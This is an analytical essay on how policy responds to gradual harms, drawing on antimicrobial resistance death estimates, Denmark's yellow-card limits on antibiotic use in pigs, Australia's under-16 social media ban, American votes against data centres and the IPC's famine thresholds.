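Suppose a patient with leukaemia catches a resistant infection in hospital and dies of it. The death certificate may give leukaemia as the underlying cause, so nobody can measure the harm by counting certificates. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, instead combined five estimates:

- the number of deaths that involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whatever the official cause
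- the share of those deaths due to each type of infection, such as pneumonia
- the share of each type that each bacterium caused
- the percentage of each bacterium's infections that resisted a given drug
- the extra risk of death that came with resistance

Researchers count deaths from resistance in two ways. Attributable deaths would not have happened if the drugs had worked against the same infections. Associated deaths would not have happened without the resistant infections. If 100 people catch a resistant infection and 20 die of it, but 15 of those 20 would have died even if the drugs had worked, then 20 deaths are associated with resistance and 5 of those are attributable to it.

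Naghavi and colleagues estimate that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 were associated with resistance, including 1.14 million attributable to it. The ratio of the two figures is close to the one in the example, and suggests that resistance raised an infected patient's risk of death by roughly a third on average. The two figures are easy to confuse. A summary in The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) links resistance to more than a million deaths and 4.7 million "others", which counts the attributable deaths twice.

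Both figures depend heavily on modelling. The data on sepsis came from only 23 countries, and the researchers applied the results to 204. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* says that 48 percent of countries did not report resistance data to the World Health Organization's surveillance system in 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable data. The true toll may be higher in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths as we thought* (2026) describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, where resistance accounted for a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had estimated.

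Global deaths from antimicrobial resistance barely rose between 1990 and 2019, but from 1990 to 2021 they fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over. Vaccines and clean water prevent infections, so deaths can fall even while antibiotics become less effective. Deaths attributable to resistance to carbapenems, which doctors often reserve for infections that other antibiotics cannot cure, rose from 127,000 to 216,000 between 1990 and 2021.

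### Warnings from 1945 onwards

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He imagined a Mr X who treats a sore throat with too little penicillin, breeds resistant bacteria and infects his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works. Fleming blamed Mr X for her death, but in real cases doctors can rarely trace a resistant infection back to the person whose treatment produced it.

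Farmers had found that small doses of antibiotics in feed made healthy animals grow faster. In the late 1960s, resistant gut infections killed babies in hospitals on Teesside, and the British government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann to examine antibiotic use on farms. Its 1969 report recommended that farmers stop using drugs important for human medicine, such as penicillin, as growth promoters. Britain adopted the rule, but vets could still prescribe the same drugs to prevent disease, so farms went on using them.

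In 1986, Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters. Its farmers had asked for the ban because they feared losing consumers' trust. Denmark phased out growth promoters in the 1990s and banned them completely in 2000, and the European Union banned them in 2006, according to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*. The EU ban came 37 years after the Swann report.

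Denmark also showed how one use of a drug can replace another. Total antibiotic use in Danish animals fell by 35 percent between 1996 and 2003, but the amount given as treatment roughly doubled, largely because newly weaned pigs received more.

### Ten million deaths a year

In 2014, the British government asked the economist Jim O'Neill to lead a review of resistance. His first paper, published that December, estimated that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 unless the world responded. The review's final report, with its recommendations, followed in 2016. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance by 2050?*, traced the number to a model by the consultancy KPMG. For bacterial infections, the model worked as follows:

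1. KPMG took rates of bloodstream infection from a European network in which large specialist hospitals were overrepresented, and applied them to whole countries. For countries outside the network, it multiplied the network's average rate by the population.
2. It multiplied the number of infections by the share that were resistant, for three common bacteria.
3. It scaled up the result to include lung, urinary and surgical infections. The ratios came from two studies, one with 12 relevant bloodstream infections and the other with four.
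4. It multiplied by the chance that a resistant infection would cause a death, using rates from an earlier European report that did not explain how it had derived them.
5. For the future, it apparently assumed that resistance would soon rise by 40 percentage points and that the number of infections would double.

The last step alone can greatly increase the estimated number of deaths. If 100 people have an infection, 20 percent of the infections are resistant, and resistance kills a tenth of the patients with resistant infections, 2 people die. If the number of infections doubles and 60 percent are resistant, 12 people die, six times as many. De Kraker and colleagues knew of no data that supported this scenario. They also objected that the review gave no range of uncertainty, and that hospitals that test only their sickest patients will overestimate the share of infections that are resistant.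 O'Neill's team had called its figures "broad brush estimates", but people usually quoted the number without that caveat.

Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths and 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050. The attributable figure is the fairer one to compare with O'Neill's 10 million, because KPMG was estimating deaths caused by resistance. It is about a fifth of O'Neill's total, although the associated figure is much closer. The comparison is still rough, because O'Neill's total also included deaths from resistant malaria and HIV.

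O'Neill's forecast drew attention to resistance. Naghavi and colleagues credit it with helping to establish resistance as one of the most pressing threats to health. In 2024, the president of the UN General Assembly still cited up to 10 million deaths a year, according to IISD's *Countries commit to increased action on antimicrobial resistance*. The effect of that attention is less clear. WHO's members adopted a global action plan in 2015, and the UN held a high-level meeting on resistance in 2016, but the members had asked for the plan in May 2014, before O'Neill published anything. Britain set up the Fleming Fund, partly in response to his review, to improve data on resistance in poorer countries. The fund later helped pay for the study that produced the lower forecast.

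De Kraker and colleagues feared that unreliable numbers would undermine the fight against resistance. There is little sign that the 10 million figure did, at least in diplomacy. It was much less useful for deciding what to do, because a government can't tell from it which infections to prevent first or whether its policies are working.

### The UN target for 2030

In a 2024 declaration, UN members promised to cut deaths associated with antimicrobial resistance by 10 percent by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million to about 4.46 million. The baseline comes from *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022). The declaration also included a $100 million fund for poorer countries, an independent scientific panel and a review meeting in 2029, according to pharmaphorum's *World leaders seek 10% cut in antibiotic resistance deaths*.

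The estimate of 4.71 million for 2021 seems to put the world almost halfway to the target, which was set three years later. But infections other than COVID-19 fell during the pandemic, so the improvement may not have lasted. Some of the apparent progress could also be a change in measurement, because the two estimates come from different studies and the later one used revised methods and a slightly different list of bacteria.

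Deaths are instead forecast to rise, from 4.71 million in 2021 to 8.22 million in 2050. If they rose by the same number each year, they would reach about 5.8 million in 2030, 30 percent above the target. The rise may not be that steady, but the world looks likely to miss the target without a large change in policy. In November 2026, WHO was still using the death estimates for 2021, so nobody can say with much confidence how much has changed since the declaration.

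WHO said at the time that progress was too slow. Nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan, but The Straits Times reports that only 42 countries have one that is funded, used and checked. Only 36 percent of countries have a laboratory that can test for all the bacteria and fungi WHO monitors. In May 2026, WHO's members adopted a new ten-year global plan (WHO, *The World Health Assembly adopts updated Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026) after months of argument over sharing medical technology (Health Policy Watch, *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*).

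Counting associated deaths also makes the target harder to interpret, because two countries could report equal progress after saving very different numbers of lives. In the invented example, making all 100 infections treatable would remove 20 deaths from the count but save only 5 lives, because the other 15 patients would still die of infections that no longer resisted the drugs. Preventing the infections would also remove 20 deaths from the count, but would save all 20 people.

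Using fewer antibiotics would achieve only part of the reduction the target requires. Singer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* that 10 percent lower use in people would mean 38,000 fewer attributable deaths a year. At the global ratio of associated to attributable deaths, that would mean about 157,000 fewer associated deaths, roughly a third of the required reduction. The estimate relies on comparisons between countries, which can't prove that lower use would have this effect.

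Cutting antibiotic use could also cause deaths where people already struggle to get the drugs. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, and that new drugs against one important group of bacteria would prevent 11 million.

### Yellow cards for Danish pig farmers

Denmark has tried a much narrower approach. Pigs receive about three-quarters of the country's veterinary antibiotics, and their use was rising in the years to 2009. Antunes and Jensen (2020), in *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage in Danish Pig Production*, recount that the responsible minister decided in January 2010 to act on the increase. Without waiting for an accident or scandal, the government set a limit on each herd's use, and exceeding it triggered a penalty.

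The unit is the animal daily dose, the standard amount of a drug needed to treat one pig of a given age group for a day. Regulators divide a herd's doses by the number of pigs and the number of days. Twenty-eight doses per 100 pigs per day means that roughly 28% of the pigs are treated on an average day. A farmer with 1,000 weaned piglets could use an average of 280 doses a day under a limit of 28.

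The government originally set the limits at twice the national average and expected 5 to 10 percent of herds to exceed them, according to Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri's *B 29* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament. It then lowered them repeatedly. Antunes and Jensen give the limits for the first few years:

| Limit in force from | Sows and sucking piglets | Weaned piglets | Pigs for slaughter |
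|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | 5.2 | 28 | 8 |
| June 2013 | 5 | 25 | 7 |
| November 2014 | 4.3 | 22.9 | 5.9 |
| April 2017 | 4.1 | 21.8 | 5.6 |
| January 2018 | 3.8 | 20.2 | 5.2 |

The limits for 2017 and later are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the government began weighting some drugs more heavily than others. But unlike a limit tied to recent purchases, the limit did not rise when farmers used more. Farmers also could not change it, whereas American distributors set their own limits on opioid orders.

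A farmer who exceeds the limit faces up to three stages. Fødevarestyrelsen's *Bekendtgørelse om særlige foranstaltninger til nedbringelse af antibiotikaforbruget i svinebesætninger*, an order that the Danish food agency issued in 2018, describes them:

- **Yellow card:** The farmer has nine months to get below the limit. The agency may visit unannounced and may ban certain repeat prescriptions of antibiotics for mixing into feed or water.
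- **Stricter supervision:** If use is still too high, or exceeds the limit again within a year, the farmer must bring in a second vet with no financial ties to the first. The vet writes an action plan, and the farmer has five months to comply.
- **Red card:** If that fails, the agency can order the farmer to keep fewer pigs in the same space until average use over nine months falls below the limit.

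The farmer pays for all of this, including the second vet. The agency can withdraw a card if the data were wrong or if a serious disease outbreak justified the extra treatment.

### What happened to antibiotic use

The government wanted to cut antibiotic use by 10 percent by 2013. Use per pig fell by 25 percent between 2009 and 2011, according to the *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, an assessment by two EU agencies. Most of the reduction was in oral drugs for gut infections, possibly because some farmers stopped routinely treating whole groups of pigs when a few were ill.

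Much of the fall came before any farmer had received a card, evidently because farmers took the threat seriously. In June and July 2010, the government wrote to farmers whose antibiotic use was near or above the planned limits. Between the second quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011, use fell by about half among the herds of weaned piglets that had used the most. The government issued the first cards in August 2011.

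Some of that fall was probably a return towards the average, because Antunes and Jensen had grouped herds by their use in 2008 and 2009. Use in the lowest group rose slightly, which fits this explanation. But a return towards the average cannot explain a fall of a quarter across the whole country. There was no comparison group of Danish farms without the scheme, so the timing of the decline is the main evidence that the scheme caused it.

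Later progress was slower. *No Clear Effect of Initiating Vaccination against Common Endemic Infections* reports that treatment fell by 14 percent between 2010 and 2014. Over ten years, the scheme helped to cut use by just over 30 percent, according to Euromeat News' *Updates in Danish "Yellow Card Scheme" for antibiotics*. Use then rose slightly, especially after Denmark phased out medicinal zinc, which farmers had given to newly weaned pigs. In response, the government announced that it would cut limits on antibiotic use by 20 percent from the start of 2026, according to 3tres3's *Denmark to significantly lower antibiotic use limit in pigs* (2025). The government aims to bring total use 8 percent below its 2018 level by the end of 2027.

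### Evasion, side effects and a forgotten penalty

Some of the early improvement came from how doses were counted rather than from lower use. Until 2014, the official daily dose could differ between two brands of the same drug. If one brand's official dose was 10 milligrams per kilogram and another's was 20, a vet who switched to the second could prescribe the same amount of drug and halve the number of recorded doses. In 2011 and 2013, prescriptions shifted towards brands with higher official doses, and Antunes and Jensen think this partly explains why actual use rose between 2012 and 2014. In 2014, the government set a single official dose for all products with the same active ingredient and method of delivery.

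Farmers could also benefit from inaccurate records of herd size. The scheme divided doses by the number of pigs in an official register, and many farms had far fewer pigs for slaughter than the register showed. A farm with 1,000 pigs but 2,000 on the register could give each pig twice the permitted amount without getting a card.

A limit on treatment could also leave sick animals untreated. The early fall in antibiotic use had no visible effect on chronic pleurisy, a lung condition, but that is only one disease. The draft of the latest cut would lower the limit for weaned piglets from 17.2 to 13.8 doses. In response, Landbrug & Fødevarer (2025), which represents Danish farming, warned that the lower limits could in some situations restrict farmers' ability to treat sick pigs. Den Danske Dyrlægeforening (2025), the Danish veterinary association, agreed that the scheme had reduced antibiotic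 use but wanted temporary exemptions for herds with outbreaks of lung disease.

The penalties did not always work either. In 2015, the food agency stopped checking whether farmers with yellow cards should face stricter supervision. Miljø- og Fødevareministeriet's *MOF Alm.del* (2020) attributes this to a misunderstanding between two parts of the agency after the agency reorganised its casework. The agency corrected the mistake only in 2020, after failing to follow up on as many as 29 herds since 2016. It had continued to issue yellow cards, so the scheme would have looked normal to most farmers.

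The same Danish rules that limit antibiotics also limit how many animals may die each year, for example 14 percent of sows. But a farm that exceeds a mortality limit faces no penalty and does not have to produce a plan. The veterinary association considers the mortality limits ineffective for that reason and has asked the government to introduce a consequence for exceeding them.

### Why a limit worked on farms

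The Danish government's VetStat database has recorded the medicines used in each herd since 2000, according to the Danish Veterinary, Food, Agriculture and Fisheries Agency's *National Action Plan Against Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals and Food*, so officials could identify heavy users before they wrote the first warning letter. Each herd also had one person responsible for it, and the food agency had the legal power to make that person act.

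The UN target has none of these advantages. Researchers estimate the deaths years later, partly from other countries' data. Resistance found in one country may have developed through prescriptions in several others, so no government is clearly responsible for it. If deaths are too high at the 2029 review meeting, the UN cannot order a country to change its hospitals the way the food agency can order a farmer to keep fewer pigs.

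The farm limit was also easier to meet, because farmers and their vets directly control how much antibiotic they use. A health minister has much less control over deaths from resistant infections, which also depend on ageing, sanitation and what other countries do. Governments could instead limit antibiotic use in people, and a rich country with good prescription records might do so successfully. But a single global limit would be dangerous, because many people still die for lack of antibiotics.

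Denmark's success is also narrower than the UN's goal. The scheme reduced the amount of antibiotics given to pigs, but that does not show how many resistant infections it prevented in people. A regulator can enforce a limit on antibiotic use much more easily than a limit on deaths, but still needs evidence that lower use reduces deaths.

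## Social media and data centres: action without a disaster

In November 2024, Australia's parliament voted to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts, although researchers still disagreed about whether social media was harming them. This was much weaker evidence than Danish officials had when they limited antibiotic use on pig farms, because they already knew how much each farm used. Two years after the Australian vote, voters in dozens of American towns restricted data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. No disaster preceded the Australian ban or the American restrictions, so both count against the claim that gradual harms prompt no action.

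### From early studies to a minimum age

Depression among American teenagers began to rise in the early 2010s, around when many of them got smartphones. The psychologist Jean Twenge made the connection famous in a 2017 article for *The Atlantic*.

The argument began to focus on one company in September 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied from Facebook (now Meta, which also owns Instagram). In one presentation, company researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body image issues for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The girls' own reports are weak evidence of cause, but the documents suggested that the company had known of a problem.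 Haugen testified to the US Senate three weeks later, and in October 2023 more than 40 states sued Meta.

In March 2024, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller that blamed smartphones and social media for the decline in teenagers' mental health and proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said that his wife read it and told him to do something about the problem. He asked a former chief justice to draft a state law, and the national parliament passed its own law on 29 November.

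The law took effect on 10 December 2025. Ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, must take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty.

### A dispute over small numbers

In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents, mostly American and British, and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues objected that this figure combined social media with television, and girls with boys. When they reanalysed the data in 2022 for girls and social media alone, their results corresponded to roughly 1 to 6 percent of the variation. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 365 Australians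 aged 10 to 15 just before the ban. Having used social media, having an account and starting young each explained between 1 and 5 percent of the variation in symptoms of anxiety or depression.

Suppose researchers split teenagers into two equal groups, heavier and lighter social media users. If use explains 5 percent of the variation in symptoms, about 57 percent of the heavier users will have worse symptoms than the typical teenager, compared with 43 percent of the lighter users. If use explains 0.4 percent, those figures are about 52 and 48 percent.

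Neither figure shows that social media causes the symptoms, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. Christopher Ferguson's 2024 review of 27 experiments put the average benefit of using less social media at 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times, and estimated in 2022 that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Sceptics cite Ferguson's review and supporters of regulation cite the Facebook study, although the two effects are almost the same size. Either would move a typical person only from the 50th to about the 53rd or 54th percentile.

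Haidt argues that averages like Ferguson's mix very short experiments with longer ones, and that experiments on individuals miss harm to groups. For example, a girl who quits Instagram on her own loses touch with friends who stay. Braghieri's study largely avoids the second problem because Facebook reached whole colleges at once, but it concerns students on an early version of the site, not 13-year-olds on TikTok. An average may also hide differences between adolescents. Li and colleagues cite a study in which social media use was associated with feeling better for some, worse for others, and little or no different for the rest.

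Social media's average effect on teenagers' mental health is probably small, but the effect could still be serious for some. Nobody has shown that social media caused most of the rise in depression. Governments are acting anyway. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study of teenagers in Bradford, England, predicted that they would, and cites a 2024 survey in which 72 percent of British adults supported banning social media for under-16s. The British government announced a ban in June 2026.

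### Three months of the Australian law

*Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares answers from 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, before the law took effect and three months after.

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
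| Children who said most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell more than use did, partly because children can watch YouTube or TikTok without logging in. Half of the children who kept an account said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most reported little or no change in their well-being, but because so many were still online, this is almost no evidence about whether leaving social media would help.

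A separate study of 408 adolescents by Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, found that more than 85 percent of under-16s still used the restricted platforms. Use did not differ detectably between those just under 16 and those just over. However, the researchers planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a modest one. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16, a possible sign that the Act had some effect.

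*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 27 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds complied, and that the average teenager wanted around three-quarters of their peers to comply first. Bursztyn and colleagues expect compliance to fall unless enforcement changes. The group effect Haidt described is working against the law he inspired, because most teenagers won't leave social media until their friends do.

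The government has responded by getting tougher. In June it said it would double the maximum fine (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). In November, the country's High Court heard two constitutional challenges, one from a rights group and one from the online forum Reddit (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

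### The American trials

American courts acted by deciding individual plaintiffs' cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

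A federal trial followed in August. During jury selection, no prospective juror would say that Facebook or Instagram was safe for children (Law360's *Jury Picked For Meta Social Media Addiction Trial*). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). It settled the second Los Angeles case on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

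None of this resolves the scientific dispute. A jury can find that a product harmed one person even if its average effect is close to zero, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial, whatever the evidence.

### Forty-one ballots

In August 2025, the city council of Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved an agreement for a $15 billion data centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The campus would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts of electricity. Opponents responded with a ballot initiative, according to Ballotpedia, and in April 2026 voters passed it by roughly two to one. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) describes it as a restriction on future data centres, so it did not stop the campus that had prompted it. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres altogether, by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business,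 *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

The midterm elections on 3 November included 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory questions, and voters went against data centres in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio alone had 21. Granville and Piqua, for example, banned all data centres, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

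Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only victory. He describes complaints about utility bills, water and air pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control.

The results exaggerate how united Americans are, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and people are most likely to collect signatures where opposition is already strong. But opposition extends beyond those towns. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

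Higher electricity bills build up gradually, and a household can't tell how much of its bill is due to data centres, just as a graduate can't tell whether they missed out on a job because of AI. Voters could act without knowing this, because a developer has to apply to build on a particular site and a council has to approve or reject the application. Residents could therefore object before their bills rose, and they had an obvious company to blame.

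### What stood in for an event

A leak, a book, a trial, a vote and a resignation each partly substituted for a triggering event. The resignation came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The threat itself had hardly changed, just as the threat from AIDS had hardly changed when Rock Hudson's death drew attention to it.

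| Substitute | Visible victim or cost | Organised group | Decision with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook leak | Teenage girls | State attorneys general | None at first; lawsuits later |
| *The Anxious Generation* | Readers' own children | Parents' campaigns | Vote in Australia's parliament |
| Los Angeles trial | One young woman | Plaintiffs' lawyers | Verdict |
| Data centre ballots | Bills, water and air | Local residents | Election day |
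| Coxon's resignation | None yet | AI safety groups | None |

The ballots had all three features from the start, and Port Washington went from a council decision to a referendum in under eight months. The leak had a victim but no decision attached, and Australia didn't legislate until more than three years later. The missing date may have caused the delay, though two histories can't prove it, particularly as they come from different countries. A deadline forces people to decide before their attention fades, and Coxon's warning didn't create one.

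Nobody can identify who missed out on the missing white-collar jobs or when, and unions mostly represent people who already have jobs. Doctors who lose skills have professional associations that could speak up, but a patient whose doctor overlooks a growth may never find out. A hospital's decision to buy an AI system has a date, but nobody has lost any skill at that point. The decline of public knowledge is even less likely to prompt action, because a programmer who finds no answer on a forum doesn't know that someone would once have written one.

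Emotional reliance on chatbots has come closest to following social media's path, through lawsuits over deaths. Fading oversight could plausibly follow the same path after a leak, but only if a company had tested its reviewers and the leaked results showed that they were missing most errors.

### Acting on the wrong target

These substitutes favour harms that people can see and blame on someone, which may not be the largest harms. The data centre votes are the biggest popular revolt against AI infrastructure so far, but they restrict buildings and don't address how carefully people check AI's work or how much they rely on its advice. They may not even lower bills, because utilities and power markets can spread the cost of new demand across a region, so a town that refuses a data centre may still help pay for one elsewhere. If developers move to places where residents are less organised, the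 pollution moves too. Mahoney reports that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour.

Australia's ban may also have missed the cause of the harm. If the cause is feeds that keep people scrolling, a ban on accounts leaves those feeds unchanged, and teenagers can join them at 16. More children now use Pinterest, which the regulator does not treat as restricted, and fewer parents know what their children are doing online. Some of the child-safety measures in the American settlement could address the problem more directly, because they change the platforms themselves.

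Still, a poorly targeted law can improve if someone checks its results. Australia's regulator surveyed 4,121 children before the social media ban and plans to follow them for more than two years, and the government must review the law. Monterey Park's data centre ban, by contrast, will stand until voters reverse it.

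## Famine classification: a threshold set by formula

American voters restricted data centres without first agreeing how much harm would justify doing so. Governments and aid agencies have an agreed scale for hunger, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which sorts places into five phases, the worst of which is famine. A food crisis usually builds over months, as harvests fail, prices rise and families sell their animals, and it may never include a day that stands out from the day before. The IPC uses a formula to decide when a crisis has become a famine.

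### Five phases and three conditions

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization developed the IPC in 2004, and 19 humanitarian organisations and regional bodies now oversee it, according to Dawn. Analysts assign households to phases. They then give an area the worst phase that at least 20 percent of its households have reached or passed. If 5 percent of households are in Phase 5, 10 percent in Phase 4 and 30 percent in Phase 3, the area is in Phase 3, because only 15 percent are in Phase 4 or worse.

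Analysts also compare malnutrition and deaths with fixed cut-offs for each phase (USAID, 2023). The last column gives the response that the IPC's technical manual calls for.

| Phase | Children acutely malnourished | Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Minimal | Under 5% | Under 1 | Build resilience |
| 2, Stressed | 5–10% | Under 1 | Protect livelihoods |
| 3, Crisis | 10–15% | Under 1 | Urgent action to reduce food shortages |
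| 4, Emergency | 15–30% | 1–2 | Urgent action to save lives |
| 5, Famine | 30% or more | 2 or more | Urgent action to stop mass death |

An area is in famine only if it meets three conditions, which IPC's *SUDAN* (2025) gives in their current form:

- At least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height. Where the causes of malnutrition are rapidly getting worse, 15 percent judged by arm circumference is enough.
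- Each day, at least 2 in every 10,000 people, or 4 in every 10,000 children under five, die of causes other than injury.

At two deaths per 10,000 people per day, 7.3 percent of the population would die within a year. A starving household is in "Catastrophe", which is also Phase 5, even if its area does not meet all three conditions for famine.

### From survey to announcement

Survey teams from aid agencies and health ministries weigh and measure children, and ask families what they have eaten and who has died. A team of analysts, usually working with the national government, combines the results and proposes a phase. If the analysts find famine or cannot agree, the IPC can call in its Famine Review Committee, made up of up to seven outside experts who serve as volunteers. A government or senior UN officials usually announce a famine, based on the IPC's evidence. The IPC does not declare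 famines itself, as Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* explains.

The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* argues that the public should know more about who makes these decisions. The committee's August 2025 report on Gaza does name its members and their employers. It also lists two IPC officials as chairs, so the committee is not fully separate from the organisation whose work it checks. But it sometimes overrules the analysts. In November 2025, it rejected their finding of famine in Sudan's Western Nuba Mountains and recommended Phase 4 instead.

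### A district that narrowly misses

Suppose a district of 100,000 people has had a year of drought, and a survey produces these invented results:

| Condition | Threshold | District |
|---|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | 20% | 22% |
| Children acutely malnourished | 30% | 33% |
| Deaths per 10,000 people a day | 2 | 1.8 |

A district where 18 people die each day is in Phase 4 because the famine threshold for a district of its size is 20. A neighbouring district of the same size with 20 deaths a day could be in famine.

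The survey team could hardly tell these districts apart. If it asks 600 families of five about the past 90 days, a rate of 1.8 corresponds to about 49 deaths and a rate of 2 to 54. With a sample that small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.4. The survey also averages over three months, so if the death rate rose steadily from 1.2 to 2.4 in that time, the result would be 1.8, even though the district had passed the threshold about a month before the survey.

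The district might have had a better chance of a famine classification if nobody had surveyed deaths. The IPC can classify a famine "with reasonable evidence" when two thresholds have clearly been reached and analysts judge from other information that the third probably has. Without a survey, reports of new graves might have been enough to support that judgment.

A critique in *The Lancet*, described in Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul amid delayed responses*, argues that the IPC developed its death threshold for rural Africa and that it suits middle-income cities badly. If 0.5 people in 10,000 normally die each day, deaths must quadruple to reach the threshold of 2. In a younger or healthier population where the normal rate is 0.1, they must rise twentyfold. A threshold based on the increase in deaths would correct for this, but analysts would need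 to know the normal rate, and a fixed number is easier to compare between countries.

### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

The UN declared famine in two areas of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. In a 2013 study, Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson used mortality surveys and a statistical model to estimate that there were about 258,000 more deaths than normal between October 2010 and April 2012, including those of 133,000 children under five. About half of the deaths came before the declaration.

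This formula makes some delay unavoidable. People usually go hungry, then lose weight, then die, so the death rate tends to be the last of the three measures to reach its threshold. Donors could have acted sooner, because FEWS NET, an early-warning network funded by the US government, had been warning about Somalia since 2010. But most of the money arrived after the declaration. Aid also faced two obstacles that an earlier declaration would not have removed. The armed group al-Shabaab had expelled many agencies from the worst-hit areas, and other agencies feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if their supplies reached the group.

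In 2017, another severe drought threatened Somalia, and donors acted on a forecast. The World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2025) lists 439,000 people in Phase 4 and none in Phase 5 as of that January, when the committee reviewed the projection. Within months, agencies were reaching about three million people a month with food or cash, and no famine followed. Many people still died, and a study led by Abdihamid Warsame estimated roughly 45,000 excess deaths in 2017 and 2018, although the figure is very uncertain.

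The difference between 45,000 and 258,000 deaths suggests that acting early saves many lives, but it does not measure how many, because other conditions also differed. In 2017 aid workers could reach more of the country, mobile payments made it easier to send people cash, and donors remembered 2011. The episode shows that donors can respond to a forecast without waiting for a declaration.

### Sudan: famine where surveyors cannot go

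War broke out in Sudan in April 2023. In August 2024, the Famine Review Committee found famine in Zamzam, a large camp for displaced people in North Darfur. That December, Sudan's government accused the IPC of publishing unreliable reports and withdrew from the system, which relies on official cooperation. The IPC still announced famine in five areas shortly afterward.

In November 2025, the IPC reported famine in the towns of El Fasher and Kadugli. It classified both under its special rules for places that aid workers can barely reach, so poor access does not always prevent a finding. Conditions in Dilling, another besieged town, were probably similar to those in Kadugli, but the IPC could not classify it because even the minimum evidence was missing.

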